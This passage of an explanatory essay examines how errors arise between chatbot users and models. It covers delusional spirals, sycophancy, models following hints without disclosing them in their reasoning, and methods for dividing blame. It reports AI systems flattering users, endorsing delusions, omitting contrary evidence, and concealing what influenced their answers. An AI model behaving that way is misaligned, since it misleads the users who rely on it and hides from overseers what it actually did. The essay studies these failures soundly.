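The user's influence on the chatbot has by far the largest coefficient, 5.68, against 1.25 for the chatbot's influence on the user. By itself, 5.68 would multiply the odds by almost 300. But its half-life is only 0.46 turns, so more than three-quarters of it has gone by the time the chatbot replies. What remains is 5.68 × e^(−1.51), or about 1.25, which multiplies the odds by 3.5. The same calculation for the other pathways gives the effect of a single delusional message:

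| Pathway | Half-life in turns | Odds of a delusion in the next message | Odds in the third message after |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 0.46 | × 3.5 | × 1.1 |
| Chatbot to user | 0.81 | × 1.7 | × 1.1 |
| User to user | 2.40 | × 2.1 | × 1.5 |
| Chatbot to chatbot | 2.52 | × 2.6 | × 1.7 |

For a typical participant, a chatbot that has seen no delusional messages has about a 7% chance of endorsing a delusion in its next reply. One delusional message from the user raises this to about 21%. A delusional message from the chatbot raises the user's chance of endorsing a delusion from about 5% to 8%.

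The chatbot's own earlier messages affect it less at first than the user's messages do, but their effect lasts long enough to build up over successive messages. According to the average estimates, if a user endorsed a delusion in every message and the chatbot's earlier replies had no effect on it, the chatbot's chance of endorsing the delusion would level off at about 28%. If the chatbot had instead already given a long run of delusional replies, and the user had endorsed no delusions, its chance of giving another would be about 80%.

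In the real conversations, the chatbot's influence on itself roughly tripled the odds on average (an increase of 1.09 in the log-odds), while each of the other three pathways multiplied them by 1.3 to 1.5. Part of this difference arises because the chatbots wrote more than twice as many delusional messages as the users, and so had more to stay consistent with. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel that keeps turning after the user pushes it.

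### Prediction is not proof of cause

This kind of evidence is known as Granger causality, after the economist Clive Granger. Series A Granger-causes series B if knowing A's past as well as B's gives better predictions of B than knowing B's past alone. This is a weaker claim than ordinary causation. A falling barometer helps to predict a storm even for someone who knows the recent weather, but it doesn't cause the storm.

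The user's state of mind could be the hidden cause in these logs. Someone who has stopped sleeping and is becoming manic may ask stranger questions before stating any delusion. A question such as "Could my equations predict the future?" doesn't count as endorsing a delusion. If the chatbot says yes and the user then agrees, the statistical model counts the idea as the chatbot's, even though it came from the user. The manager's question about the price rise could cause the same problem.

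The logs also omit some of what the users did. ChatGPT lets people regenerate an answer or edit an earlier message, which splits the conversation into branches, and the researchers had to keep only one branch. If a user kept regenerating sceptical answers until an agreeable one appeared, the chatbot would seem in the log to have endorsed the delusion unprompted.

Errors in the labels could distort the results in either direction. The human readers agreed with Gemini's label on 8 of the 12 user messages flagged as endorsing a delusion, and on 9 of the 12 chatbot messages. Random mistakes would tend to hide influence. But Gemini also received the three preceding messages with each one it labelled, and was instructed to use them only to clarify the meaning. If a delusional message still made Gemini more likely to flag the next one, the labelling would have created some of the apparent influence.

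The sample is also a problem, because Moore and colleagues left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. The data therefore exclude people who raised a strange idea, got an enthusiastic reply and forgot about it the next day. Including them would probably have lowered the estimate of the chatbot's influence on users. Mehta and colleagues also estimated a single set of decay rates for all 19 participants, so the two people who supplied nearly half of the messages had a large effect on those rates.

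The two accounts disagree about the chatbot's influence on the user, which is harder to confirm than the user's influence on the chatbot. Researchers can rerun a saved conversation to see how the chatbot's reply changes, but they can't do the same for the user's replies. A proper experiment would assign vulnerable people at random to a chatbot that endorsed their delusions, which no ethics board would allow.

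Even so, the two-way result counts against the strongest version of the rival account, in which nothing the chatbot says makes any difference. A weaker version is still possible, in which these people would have become ill anyway but the chatbot affected how soon, how severely and in what terms.

### Flattery and consistency

The usual explanation for these cases is sycophancy, which Mehta and colleagues identify with the two pathways between user and chatbot. Their estimates suggest that the effect of the chatbot's earlier replies on its later ones matters at least as much. A chatbot may keep endorsing a delusion because it has already endorsed it, whatever the user has just said. A language model continues the text it receives, and that text includes its own earlier replies. The simulated delusional spirals had no such pathway because the bot in them responded only to the user's latest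 opinion.

This seems to conflict with the experiments in which models abandoned correct answers merely because a user doubted them. Both findings may hold, because a model can give way too easily when challenged and still persist in an error that nobody questions. The analysis of the logs can't settle this, because it tracked endorsements of delusions and not the effect of corrections.

Flattery is also difficult to separate from consistency. Many of the chatbot's first endorsements were probably attempts to please the user, and it could then have kept endorsing the same ideas to stay consistent. The user's old messages may also still influence the chatbot much later. A statistical model in which the user's influence fades quickly could wrongly attribute this effect to the chatbot's own replies, which repeat the same ideas.

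A chatbot given a delusional conversation doesn't always continue it in the same way. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) gave newer models stretches of the donated conversations, including the original chatbot's replies, and had them write the next reply. GPT-4o showed delusional behaviour, such as claiming to be sentient, in 50.3% of its replies, and GPT-5.4 in 15.6%. But GPT-5.4's rate rose by about 4 percentage points for every 100 extra messages of earlier conversation it received, even after the researchers adjusted for how much delusional behaviour the earlier replies already contained. Long conversations therefore seem to carry some risk beyond a chatbot's tendency to repeat the behaviour in earlier replies.

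If consistency matters this much, tests need to cover more than a model's response to a deluded user's first message. Mehta and colleagues recommend also testing whether the model can recover after it has endorsed the delusion. A model trained only to resist flattery might pass the first test and fail the second.

### Does the same happen with ordinary errors?

Researchers can test whether a model's own words affect its later answers in everyday work, though they can't experiment on delusional users. Li, Li and colleagues (*What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, 2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, tasks such as solving maths problems and writing code, with the instructions spread over several messages. They then replayed the user's messages, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again.

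When conversations were rerun without the model's earlier replies, 303 of the 595 that had failed on tasks with a right or wrong outcome succeeded, but 195 of the 1,329 that had succeeded failed. The average score across all tasks rose only from 0.550 to 0.577 out of 1. For code it fell, perhaps because the earlier replies contained useful work. Because some answers would have changed on any second attempt, Li and colleagues also reran 40 conversations from one model, Qwen3-14B, with its earlier replies left in. Removing those replies still gave much better results than rerunning the conversations with them.

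They also removed one reply at a time from 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of them, at least one of these removals improved the result, although most made no difference. The harmful replies were not especially likely to be recent, so looking only at the last exchange before a mistake could easily miss its source.

Two other papers also suggest that conversation history can lead a model into error. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) describes "context pollution", in which a model relies too heavily on its earlier replies and carries their errors into later ones. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-4o-mini succeeded on 33 of 48 tasks when it had the conversation history and on 43 when it started from a fresh prompt.

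The chatbot's influence on itself therefore probably matters for ordinary errors, though it will sometimes preserve good work as well as mistakes. These experiments are stronger evidence of cause than the chat logs because the researchers directly changed the replies, but they did not measure anyone's beliefs.

The chatbot's influence on the user may well be weaker in ordinary work, where users keep getting outside evidence. For example, the firm's sales stayed low after the director reversed the price rise, which should have made everyone doubt the memo. Most work conversations are also much too short for influence to build up over dozens of replies.

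Even a few replies could affect the model's later answers. By the time the manager asked for a memo, the model had already attributed the fall to the price rise at least twice. If the manager had then become doubtful and asked in the same chat whether anything else could explain the fall, the model's input would have included those earlier replies, which would not have been in a new chat.

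## Why is the source of a shared error hard to identify afterwards?

Suppose that a month after the director reversed the price rise, somebody at the firm notices the failing payments and wants to know how the wrong explanation got into the memo. They could ask the manager, reread the memo or ask the model, but all of these can mislead them, and so can their own instincts about whom to blame.

### Who had the idea?

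Source memory means remembering where an idea or sentence came from, as distinct from remembering the idea itself. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) tested how well people remember sources after working with a chatbot in *The AI Memory Gap*. They had 184 people come up with five short ideas for each of eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the ocean, and then write a sentence about each idea. Participants used a chatbot running GPT-4.1 mini for half of the ideas and half of the sentences, so everyone produced all four combinations of human or AI idea and human or AI sentence.

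About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence they remembered working on, they said whether the idea, and then the wording, was their own or came from working with the AI.

| Idea | Sentence | Idea's source named correctly | Sentence's source named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Own | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Own | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
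| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

Zindulka and colleagues report these losses as odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. People who did everything themselves gave about 12 right answers about the idea for each wrong one (92.4 / 7.6). When the AI supplied the idea and the person wrote the sentence, the odds fell by 95%, to about 0.6 (37.7 / 62.3). When the person supplied the idea and the AI wrote the sentence, the odds fell by 86%, to about 1.8.

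The share of correct answers fell by 55 percentage points to 37.7%, which is worse than tossing a coin. The other 62% of the time, people claimed the chatbot's idea as their own. The odds of a correct answer fell by 95%, but that figure can make it sound as if people got almost everything wrong.

According to source-monitoring theory, which psychologists developed long before chatbots, people judge where a memory came from by its qualities, such as how something looked, when and where they encountered it, and how much mental effort it took. If these clues are weak, they rely on how familiar the idea seems or how easily it comes to mind. Someone who has turned a chatbot's idea into a sentence remembers doing that work, and can easily mistake this for a memory of having the idea.

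The table supports this. People were 30 to 43 points less likely to call an idea their own if it had come from the AI, and 28 to 42 points less likely if the AI had written the sentence, which had no bearing on whose idea it was. Part of this second effect may come from the test itself, which showed people the sentences but not the original ideas. When Zindulka and colleagues asked participants about their strategies, 58% mentioned clues such as writing style. The firm is in much the same position, because it has the memo but no record of what the manager was thinking.

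The manager thought of the price rise and the model wrote the memo. When people divided the work this way (third row of the table), they credited the AI with more than a third of their own ideas. If the manager had instead rewritten the model's argument in their own words, they might well remember finding the two supporting figures themselves.

Asking the manager how sure they are of the source wouldn't help much. Participants who had put an AI idea into their own words rated their confidence about its source at 80 out of 100 on average, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. At the end of the test, they overestimated their overall accuracy by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

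The experiment was simpler than office work in one respect. Participants using the AI had to paste in the chatbot's text and could only delete from it, whereas a real memo may mix the manager's and the chatbot's words in every sentence. But a manager probably cares more about a price rise than a paid volunteer does about ocean plastic, and can usually reread the chat. The saved chat would show who mentioned the price rise first, but not what the manager believed before the chat began. The experiment also tested memory for who wrote something, and remembering that correctly doesn't explain why the model left out the checkout.

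### Nothing false to find

Checking the memo against the spreadsheet doesn't depend on anyone's memory, but it won't reveal a wrong figure because every figure in the memo is correct. The fault is in the choice of facts, which can mislead even a user who reasons perfectly.

An omission is hard to find because nothing in the text marks it. Most omissions are also harmless, since any summary of a spreadsheet has to leave out most of the data. If a memo about a fall in sales leaves out the column on checkout failures, readers will recognise the omission as a fault only if they know that checkout failures could explain the fall, and people who need the memo probably don't know that.

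*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of someone noticing an omission. Three researchers in communication technology graded answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Le Chat without knowing which chatbot had written each answer. One question asked what public health problem had "stained" the 2024 Olympic Games. A grader objected that the answer named only one problem when there had been several. The question had asked for only one, but the grader noticed that the others were missing because he or she already knew about them.

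The graders were less alert when an answer contained plenty of material that looked relevant. In another prompt, someone who could travel only in mid-May asked for help with a trip to Japan to see the cherry blossom. Le Chat suggested three cherry blossom festivals held at other times of the year, and mentioned only at the end that the trees have usually finished flowering by mid-May. Graders rarely objected to misplaced information like this, and tended to count extra detail and a large number of references in an answer's favour.

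Hindsight creates the opposite problem, because once someone has found the failing payments, leaving them out looks like an obvious mistake. Oliveira and colleagues tried to limit hindsight in their study by having the two analysts grade each answer before they read what the graders had written. The firm can't do this with people who already know about the checkout, but it could give the spreadsheet to someone who hasn't heard the explanation and see whether they pick out the column.

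Nor can an investigator treat every one-sided answer as a fault, because the user may have been leaning the right way.

### The model's account of itself

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. If that reasoning recorded everything that shaped the answer, the firm could check it to see whether the manager's opinion had made a difference.

To test whether a model's reasoning reveals what influenced its answer, researchers ask it a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), the hint was that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, described the hint's influence in 59% of the cases where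 it switched, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without this kind of reasoning.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a larger test on 12 reasoning models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models switched to the suggested answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and larger models did not reliably acknowledge hints more often.

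How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. They acknowledged it 79.4% of the time when it was presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 53.9% of the time when it was presented as an expert's opinion. The rate was lowest, at 35.5%, when the hint was that the model had chosen the answer in an earlier conversation. This is a bad sign for long chats, where a model's earlier replies can keep influencing its later ones.

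These rates depend heavily on how researchers define disclosure. In a 2025 test by Chen and colleagues, cited by Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, perhaps because the hints were more explicit, the judging was looser or the model had changed. Even within Young's data, the rate for the expert's opinion rises from 53.9% to 97.3% under a second scoring method. That method accepted any reference to what the expert believed, whereas the main one required the reasoning to rely on it. Models therefore seem to mention an opinion much more often than they admit to following it. The firm already knows that the manager blamed the price rise, so only an admission that the model followed the manager's opinion would help.

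Users may see even less than this if they read only the final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched for references to the hint in 10,506 answers that a hint had changed:

- 55.4% had a reference in the reasoning but not in the answer.
- 32.4% had one in both.
- 11.8% had one in neither.
- 0.5% had one only in the answer.

Young describes a similar gap as models systematically suppressing the acknowledgement. A less sinister explanation is that Young's prompts asked the models to select one option, not to explain what had influenced them. Either way, the manager would be uninformed.

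The professor in these tests is also a poor stand-in for a user. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, came closer to ordinary use by giving 15 open models information about a user's outlook. In one scenario, about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, the user was either liberal or conservative. The model either received a plain summary of the user's views or had to infer them from raw material such as emails or browsing history. The information arrived in the user's message or through a tool, as it would if an assistant had searched the user's files.

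Gema and colleagues counted a preference as disclosed only if the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to it. They then calculated how often a model followed the preference silently:

silent following = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those that disclose it)

If a model follows the user's preference in half of its answers and discloses this in 60% of those, it follows the preference silently in 20% of all answers. A model that rarely discloses anything can still score low on this measure if it rarely follows the user, as happened with the OLMo models when the preference came through a tool.

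All 15 models disclosed less often when the preference came through a tool than when it was in the message, and less often when they had to infer it. If the firm's assistant could read the manager's email, it might get the price-rise theory from there and leave even less evidence that it had.

In some of the cases where the model didn't mention the user's preference, that preference may not have influenced its answer. Each preference had only two sides, and 43% to 58% of the answers followed the user's. Gema and colleagues left out cases where the model was already committed to a position without the information, but in the remaining cases it could still have reached the user's side for other reasons.

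Instructing models to name the source of everything they used didn't reliably help. It narrowed the gap between tools and messages in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven models where it narrowed, this was mainly because they had become less open about preferences in the user's message.

Gema and colleagues also had another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, read the transcripts and score how far each answer had been tailored to the user. It scored answers that followed a preference higher than answers that didn't about 71% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Letting it read the reasoning as well as the answer improved this by at most 2 percentage points.

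A model might fail to report that a user influenced its answer because it never decided to defer to the user. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* found that a user's opinion affected the model's internal processing several layers (stages of calculation) before the model retrieved an answer, and then biased what it retrieved. The model may therefore not distinguish the wrong answer from any other retrieved fact. The experiment used short factual questions, so this finding may not apply to a long chain of reasoning.

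A model can honestly acknowledge an influence and still be swayed by it. *Beyond What They Say* (2026), a study of models that read both images and text, found that adding misleading text could lead the models to acknowledge it more often and also to make more of the errors it suggested.

The manager could also ask the model, "Did my opinion affect your answer?" Bertina and Shakeri (2026) explain in *Irresponsible Counselors* that a language model keeps no memory of its own between calls. It has only the text of the conversation and whatever the surrounding software has stored, so its reply would be a new interpretation of the transcript rather than a recollection. The model might also just agree with the suggestion in the question, as some models do when a user doubts a correct answer.

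### Credit and blame

Without a reliable account from either party, people at the firm may rely on their own judgment of who is responsible. That judgment seems to depend on more than what each party did.

Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026, *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*) had 157 people play students planning their courses with a human adviser. For some of them, the adviser overlooked an invalid choice. The adviser then found the mistake using a rule book, or an AI caught it, either when the adviser asked it to check or while it was monitoring the session. Every student ended up with a valid timetable.

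People trusted the adviser less after the mistake and were less willing to use that adviser again, even though the mistake did no harm. The AI that caught the mistake gained no matching trust, and people rated it about the same as an AI that had found nothing to correct.

Only 109 participants had an AI to rate, so the experiment could have missed a small gain. The AI also never made a mistake, so participants could not learn how much its reliability mattered. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they measured trust, not responsibility. Still, the result suggests that the sales director would judge the manager, the person they dealt with, largely by the manager's own mistakes, whatever the AI did.

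*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 1,801 participants in total. Participants read about a pair of bank workers, either two humans or a human and an AI, who had made a mistake with loan applications. In some versions, participants imagined being one of the pair. The story didn't say which of the two had caused the mistake, and participants divided the responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100.

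People consistently assigned more responsibility to the human when the partner was an AI than when the partner was another person. In the first study, participants imagined that their team had discriminated against applicants. They gave themselves 47.8 out of 100 points of responsibility if they had worked with an AI and 40.8 if they had worked with a colleague. Later studies found gaps of about 9 to 14 points, whether people were judging themselves or somebody else. They didn't always blame the human more than the AI, though, since 47.8 is slightly less than half.

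Nyilasy and colleagues think this happens because people see an AI as less free to choose what it does. In one study, differences in perceived autonomy accounted statistically for a little under half of the effect. But participants rated autonomy after they had assigned responsibility, so they may have adjusted the second rating to fit the first. People also accept blame more easily for an imaginary loan than for a real mistake that could get them fired.

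Other evidence points the opposite way. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) asked 50 people about a harmful outcome involving a user and an AI. They rated the AI as much more of a cause than the user (80 versus 42 out of 100) and as more blameworthy (78 versus 45). They also thought the outcome would have been less likely without the AI than without the user.

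The two papers used different stories and scales. Nyilasy and colleagues had people divide a fixed amount of responsibility, while the other experiment had them rate each party separately, so both parties could get a high score. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), people who thought an AI had behaved badly often blamed the user too, for example for giving unclear instructions, and some blamed the developer.

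Judgements like these are not reliable evidence of where an error came from. The readers of the loan stories had no information about who had done what, yet their answers changed with the kind of partner. The manager might similarly accept the blame because the model is "only a tool", especially since users often consider an agreeable chatbot unbiased. A colleague who dislikes AI could blame the model with just as little evidence.

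### Does a joint error have a source?

Some researchers doubt that a shared error has a single source. Oliveira and colleagues argue that a chatbot and its reader can produce an error together, in what they call a "porous zone" between the model's output and the person's judgement. The model writes something fluent, and the reader takes fluency as a sign of quality, fills in gaps and stops checking once the answer seems useful. In this view, the error arises from the exchange and can't be attributed to either party alone.

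The study supports part of this argument. Its graders confused correctness with depth, gave good marks to answers with poor references, and disagreed about the same answers. They were experienced researchers who knew the study's purpose. But there were only three, all from the research team, and the team reported an overwhelming workload, which probably made them miss more.

The examples also show that we can often separate the contributions to a joint error. In the last round, the team deliberately asked about things that didn't exist, including changes to a UNESCO charter on AI education. Gemini correctly replied that there was no such charter, then listed changes to it anyway, and none of the graders reported the problem. For somebody to end up believing in the changes, the researchers had to introduce the false premise, Gemini had to speculate about it, and the graders had to let the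 answer pass, but only Gemini wrote the list.

The source of a shared error is easier to identify when each part is considered separately. At the firm, the manager supplied the false explanation, the model produced a one-sided case for it, and the director made the decision. Calling the whole episode a joint error is reasonable, but it makes each part harder to trace.

Bertina and Shakeri make the related claim that responsibility is dispersed among a model's designers, its provider, regulators and the user. That may be true, but who is responsible for a harm is a separate question from what made it more likely. A manager who asks an ordinary question in ordinary words may contribute a great deal to an error and deserve very little blame for it.

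The user and the model can also contribute to a shared error in different degrees. Suppose the model would mention the checkout in nine out of ten conversations if the manager asked a neutral question, but in only one out of ten if the manager blamed the price rise. The manager's wording would then have mattered a lot. If the model would mention it in only two out of ten conversations even after a neutral question, the wording would have mattered little, because the model would probably have left the checkout out anyway.

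Researchers have measured such differences by keeping the user's behaviour the same and changing the model. In Nee and colleagues' tests, for example, some models changed far more of their correct answers than others did after the same kind of wrong suggestion.

Such averages don't show what happened in one conversation, and the contributions to a single error needn't add up to 100%. If the model would have mentioned the checkout after a neutral question, and a less agreeable model would have mentioned it even after the manager's leading question, then changing either the question or the model would have prevented the error. By that test, each contributed 100%, because the error needed both. Dividing the error between them therefore requires a rule for splitting their joint effect.

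## How can an error be divided between user and model?

Anyone investigating the memo at the firm will want to know what caused the wrong decision, how much the manager and the model each contributed to it, and who should have prevented it. These questions are separate, since a director who signs a memo without reading it has been careless even if reading it would have revealed no errors.

### What caused it?

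A counterfactual is what would have happened if one thing had been different and the rest the same. Under the simplest counterfactual test of causation, A caused B if B would not have happened without A. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) gives a standard example where this test fails. Suzy throws a rock at a bottle and breaks it. Billy is waiting with his own rock and would have thrown it if she hadn't. The bottle would have broken anyway, so by this test Suzy's throw wasn't a cause.

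The paper uses a more careful definition, which Halpern had developed with Judea Pearl. It lets us hold other facts as they were while we imagine the change. Billy did not throw, so we hold that fixed. If Suzy had not thrown either, the bottle would be whole, so her throw caused it to break.

The firm's model may have been in Billy's position. Sales fell in the same week as the price rise, so the model might have attributed the drop to prices no matter what the manager asked. The manager's remark would then fail the simple test, but it passes the more careful one because the model did not bring up the price rise by itself.

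This definition gives only a yes or a no. For a matter of degree, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare what someone did with what they could have done instead:

δ = max(0, P(bad outcome | what they did) − P(bad outcome | the alternative))

They then multiply δ by (N − extra cost) / N. The extra cost is how much more the alternative would have cost that person. N is larger than the cost of any option and sets how much weight cost gets. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, δ may be 1, but Bob is hardly to blame for Tom's death. When there are several alternatives, they use the one that gives the highest result.

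The probabilities are those that held before the person acted, based either on what the person believed or on what they should have believed. A doctor who prescribes a drug without reading its warning about heart patients may believe it is safe, but Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would judge that doctor by what the warning said.

Suppose the chance that the firm makes the wrong decision is as follows. All four figures are invented.

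| | Neutral model | Sycophantic model |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral user | 5% | 8% |
| Biased user | 10% | 40% |

With a sycophantic model, the manager's leading question raised the risk from 8% to 40%, so δ is 32 points, and a neutral question would have taken no extra effort. But a manager who believed the model was impartial would have expected a rise of only 5 points, from 5% to 10%. How much blame the manager deserves therefore depends on whether they should have known that models tend to agree with users. The developer's blame similarly depends on what kind of users it should have expected. Its model's sycophancy adds 30 points to the risk if users are biased and 3 if they are neutral, and a developer can hardly claim to expect only neutral users.

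### Splitting the 35 points

The user's bias and the model's sycophancy together raised the risk from 5% to 40%, an increase of 35 points. Removing the user's bias alone would have lowered the risk by 32 points, and removing the model's sycophancy alone would have lowered it by 30. If we blame each party for the amount it could have prevented, the two shares add up to 62 points, which is more than the total increase.

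The same method can also assign too little blame. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) describes 100 fishermen on a lake whose fish will die out if ten or more of them overfish. Each fisherman correctly expects that at least ten others will overfish, so his own catch makes almost no difference and his blameworthiness is close to zero. All of them overfish and the fish die out, although together they could have prevented it.

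Friedenberg and Halpern therefore begin with groups. A group's blameworthiness is how far its members could have lowered the risk by acting together, reduced by the cost of doing so. Ignoring cost, the figures for the firm are 32 points for the user, 30 for the model (or its developer) and 35 for both. They then divide the total with the Shapley value, a rule that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing the gains from cooperation. To apply it here, imagine correcting the faults one at a time, in each possible order:

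| Order of correction | Saved by correcting the user | Saved by correcting the model |
|---|---|---|
| User first (40% → 8% → 5%) | 32 | 3 |
| Model first (40% → 10% → 5%) | 5 | 30 |
| Average | 18.5 | 16.5 |

The averages add up to the total of 35 points. Alone, the user's bias adds 5 points and the model's sycophancy adds 3. The other 27 arise only when both are present, which the averages don't show. The Shapley value gives half of these 27 points to each party, so the averages are close to equal, at 18.5 for the user (5 + 13.5) and 16.5 for the model (3 + 13.5).

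The even split has a mathematical justification. In 1985 H. P. Young proved that the Shapley value is the only rule that meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the group's total blame. They must not depend on how the parties are named. A party's share must not fall from one situation to another if the amount it adds to every group's blame stays the same or rises.

These conditions are reasonable, but the first assumes that all the blame can be divided. Friedenberg and Halpern mention a counterargument from Cooper (1968), who compared collective responsibility to a stew. The flavour comes from how the ingredients combine, so it makes no sense to ask what share of it is due to the carrots. The firm's 27 points also seem to come from a combination, so a report on the error would be more informative if it listed them as a separate item. The law also sometimes makes each wrongdoer liable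 for the whole loss.

The shares also depend on whom the investigator includes. Suppose the sales director could have reduced the risk to zero by checking the spreadsheet, whatever the manager and the model did. Averaging over all six orders in which the three could make their corrections gives the director 18 points, the manager 11.5 and the model 10.5. The manager's share has fallen by more than a third, though the manager did nothing differently.

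The shares also depend on how much it would have cost each party to act differently. In another of Friedenberg and Halpern's examples, a seven-member committee votes down a bill that everyone would like to see pass. A member's blameworthiness is about 0.073 if changing her vote would have cost her 2,000 units, and about 0.120 if it would have cost 500. At the firm, the manager could have asked a neutral question at no cost, while making a model less agreeable can reduce its ability to learn from users who are right. Counting these costs would probably move some blame from the developer to the manager.

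*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses the same rule to find which step caused an AI agent to fail. An agent is a model that carries out a task through a series of actions. To check the method, Shah built an artificial three-step process that goes wrong only if two particular steps both fail. The method gave those two steps shares of 0.44 and 0.45 and the third step roughly zero. The shares added up to 0.909, against a true total of 0.91. This shows that the method can recover a known answer, but Shah tested it only on artificial cases, and real conversations have no known answer to compare with.

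### What each party should have known

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, object that the Shapley value can put most blame on whoever does most of the work. This criticism is fair for some uses of the Shapley value, but it has less force here because the division above compares each party's behaviour with a better alternative. A party that did nearly all the work faultlessly would therefore get no blame. They also object that we should judge an AI by the standard it ought to meet, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner judge the careless doctor, and not only by the actual effects of its actions.

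They consider a system in which an AI handles the cases it is sure about and flags the rest for a person to decide. They compare this arrangement, a, with one in which the person decides everything, a′:

δ(a, a′) = max{0, P(error | a) − P(error | a′)}

This is the earlier formula applied to a whole system, and they reduce the result if the AI makes decisions cheaper. For a single error, they have a separate rule:

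| Would the person alone have made the error? | Did the AI flag the case? | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | The AI and whoever designed the flagging |
| Yes | No | The AI and whoever designed the flagging |
| Yes | Yes | The person |

Qi and colleagues tried the rule on chest X-rays that might show pneumonia. A weak image-recognition model played the AI and a stronger one played the doctor, so no human took part. The system made 158 errors. The "doctor" would have avoided 73 of them and made the other 85 too. The AI had flagged only two of those 85, so the rule makes the AI and its designers responsible for 156 of the 158 errors.

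Flagging the case would not have prevented 83 of those errors, more than half. Qi and colleagues admit that holding the AI responsible for them seems counterintuitive, but argue that a responsible AI should always consider whether asking a person would help. That is a good reason to criticise the AI's conduct, but a weaker one for holding it responsible for errors that would have happened anyway.

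The rule also gives an odd result for the firm. Flagging here would have meant telling the manager that the sales figures couldn't show why orders fell. The model didn't do this, and the manager, who suspected the price rise from the start, would probably have got it wrong alone. So the model and its designers would be responsible and the manager would not. In Qi and colleagues' system, information passes from the data to the AI to the person, but never from the person to the AI, so the system can't account for a leading question. Qi and colleagues also leave sequences of decisions to future research.

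### Computing responsibility from records

A provenance record is a record of which sources, people, models and steps produced a given output. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, want developers of AI agents to build such records into their systems so that responsibility becomes something one can compute. They define a party's causal contribution as

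κ = P(harm | what happened) − P(harm | the same events with that party's decisions neutralised)

A party's responsibility is proportional to κ if a reasonable person in its position could have foreseen the harm, and zero if not. Institutions that could have closed the gap, such as regulators and standards bodies, bear the rest, so all the shares add up to 1.

For the firm, κ is 32 points for the user and 30 for the model, a ratio of 52 to 48, which is very close to the Shapley value's 53 to 47. This agreement is partly luck, because κ measures the effect of changing only one party at a time. In the fishermen example, if no single fisherman's catch made any difference, κ is zero for all of them and the institutions bear everything. The formula also doesn't determine how large the institutions' share should be when individual parties contributed and could have foreseen the harm.

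The condition about foreseeing the harm has an even larger effect. Hu and colleagues hold that users can foresee a risk only if someone meaningfully informed them of it beforehand. If nobody had warned the manager that chatbots tend to agree, the manager's share would be negligible despite the 32 points. A negligible share may well be right for deciding who should have prevented the error, but it would poorly describe what caused it.

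Hu and colleagues call κ a "theoretical anchor" because nobody can observe it directly. They trained monitors to predict from an agent's first steps whether it would fail, as evidence that κ can be estimated. The monitors did much better than chance on four sets of tasks, but predicting a failure doesn't identify its cause. On web tasks, runs in which the agent kept clicking without typing anything had about a 52% risk of failure. The clicking may only have been a sign that the agent was already failing, and neutralising it might not have prevented any failures.

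### Running the conversation again

All these formulas need probabilities for events that never happened. For the model's part, an investigator can estimate them with a replay test, which means running a saved conversation again with one element changed to see whether the model's answer changes. At the firm it would go like this:

1. Restore what the model had when it gave the answer in question: the same model version, instructions, spreadsheet, earlier messages and settings.
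2. Decide beforehand what counts as the error, for example a reply that blames the price rise and doesn't mention the failed payments.
3. Run the conversation many times with the manager's original wording.
4. Run it as many times again, changing only the opinion the manager stated.
5. Compare how often the error occurs.

Suppose, to invent some more figures, that the model makes the error in 82 of 100 runs with the original wording and in 31 of 100 with neutral wording. The difference is 51 percentage points, and its 95% confidence interval is

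0.51 ± 1.96 × √(0.82 × 0.18 / 100 + 0.31 × 0.69 / 100) = 0.51 ± 0.12,

or about 39 to 63 points. The manager's opinion clearly made the error more likely.

The opinion didn't necessarily cause the error in the one answer the manager received. If each run with the original wording had a twin with neutral wording, 31 of the twins would contain the error. At most 31 of the 82 original errors would therefore have occurred anyway, so the opinion was decisive in at least 51 of them, or 62%. The other 69 twins would be free of the error, so the opinion was decisive in at most 69, or 84%. Leaving sampling error aside, the firm can say only that there is a 62% to 84% chance that this answer would have been free of the error without the manager's opinion. More runs would make the two error rates more precise but wouldn't narrow this range to a single figure.

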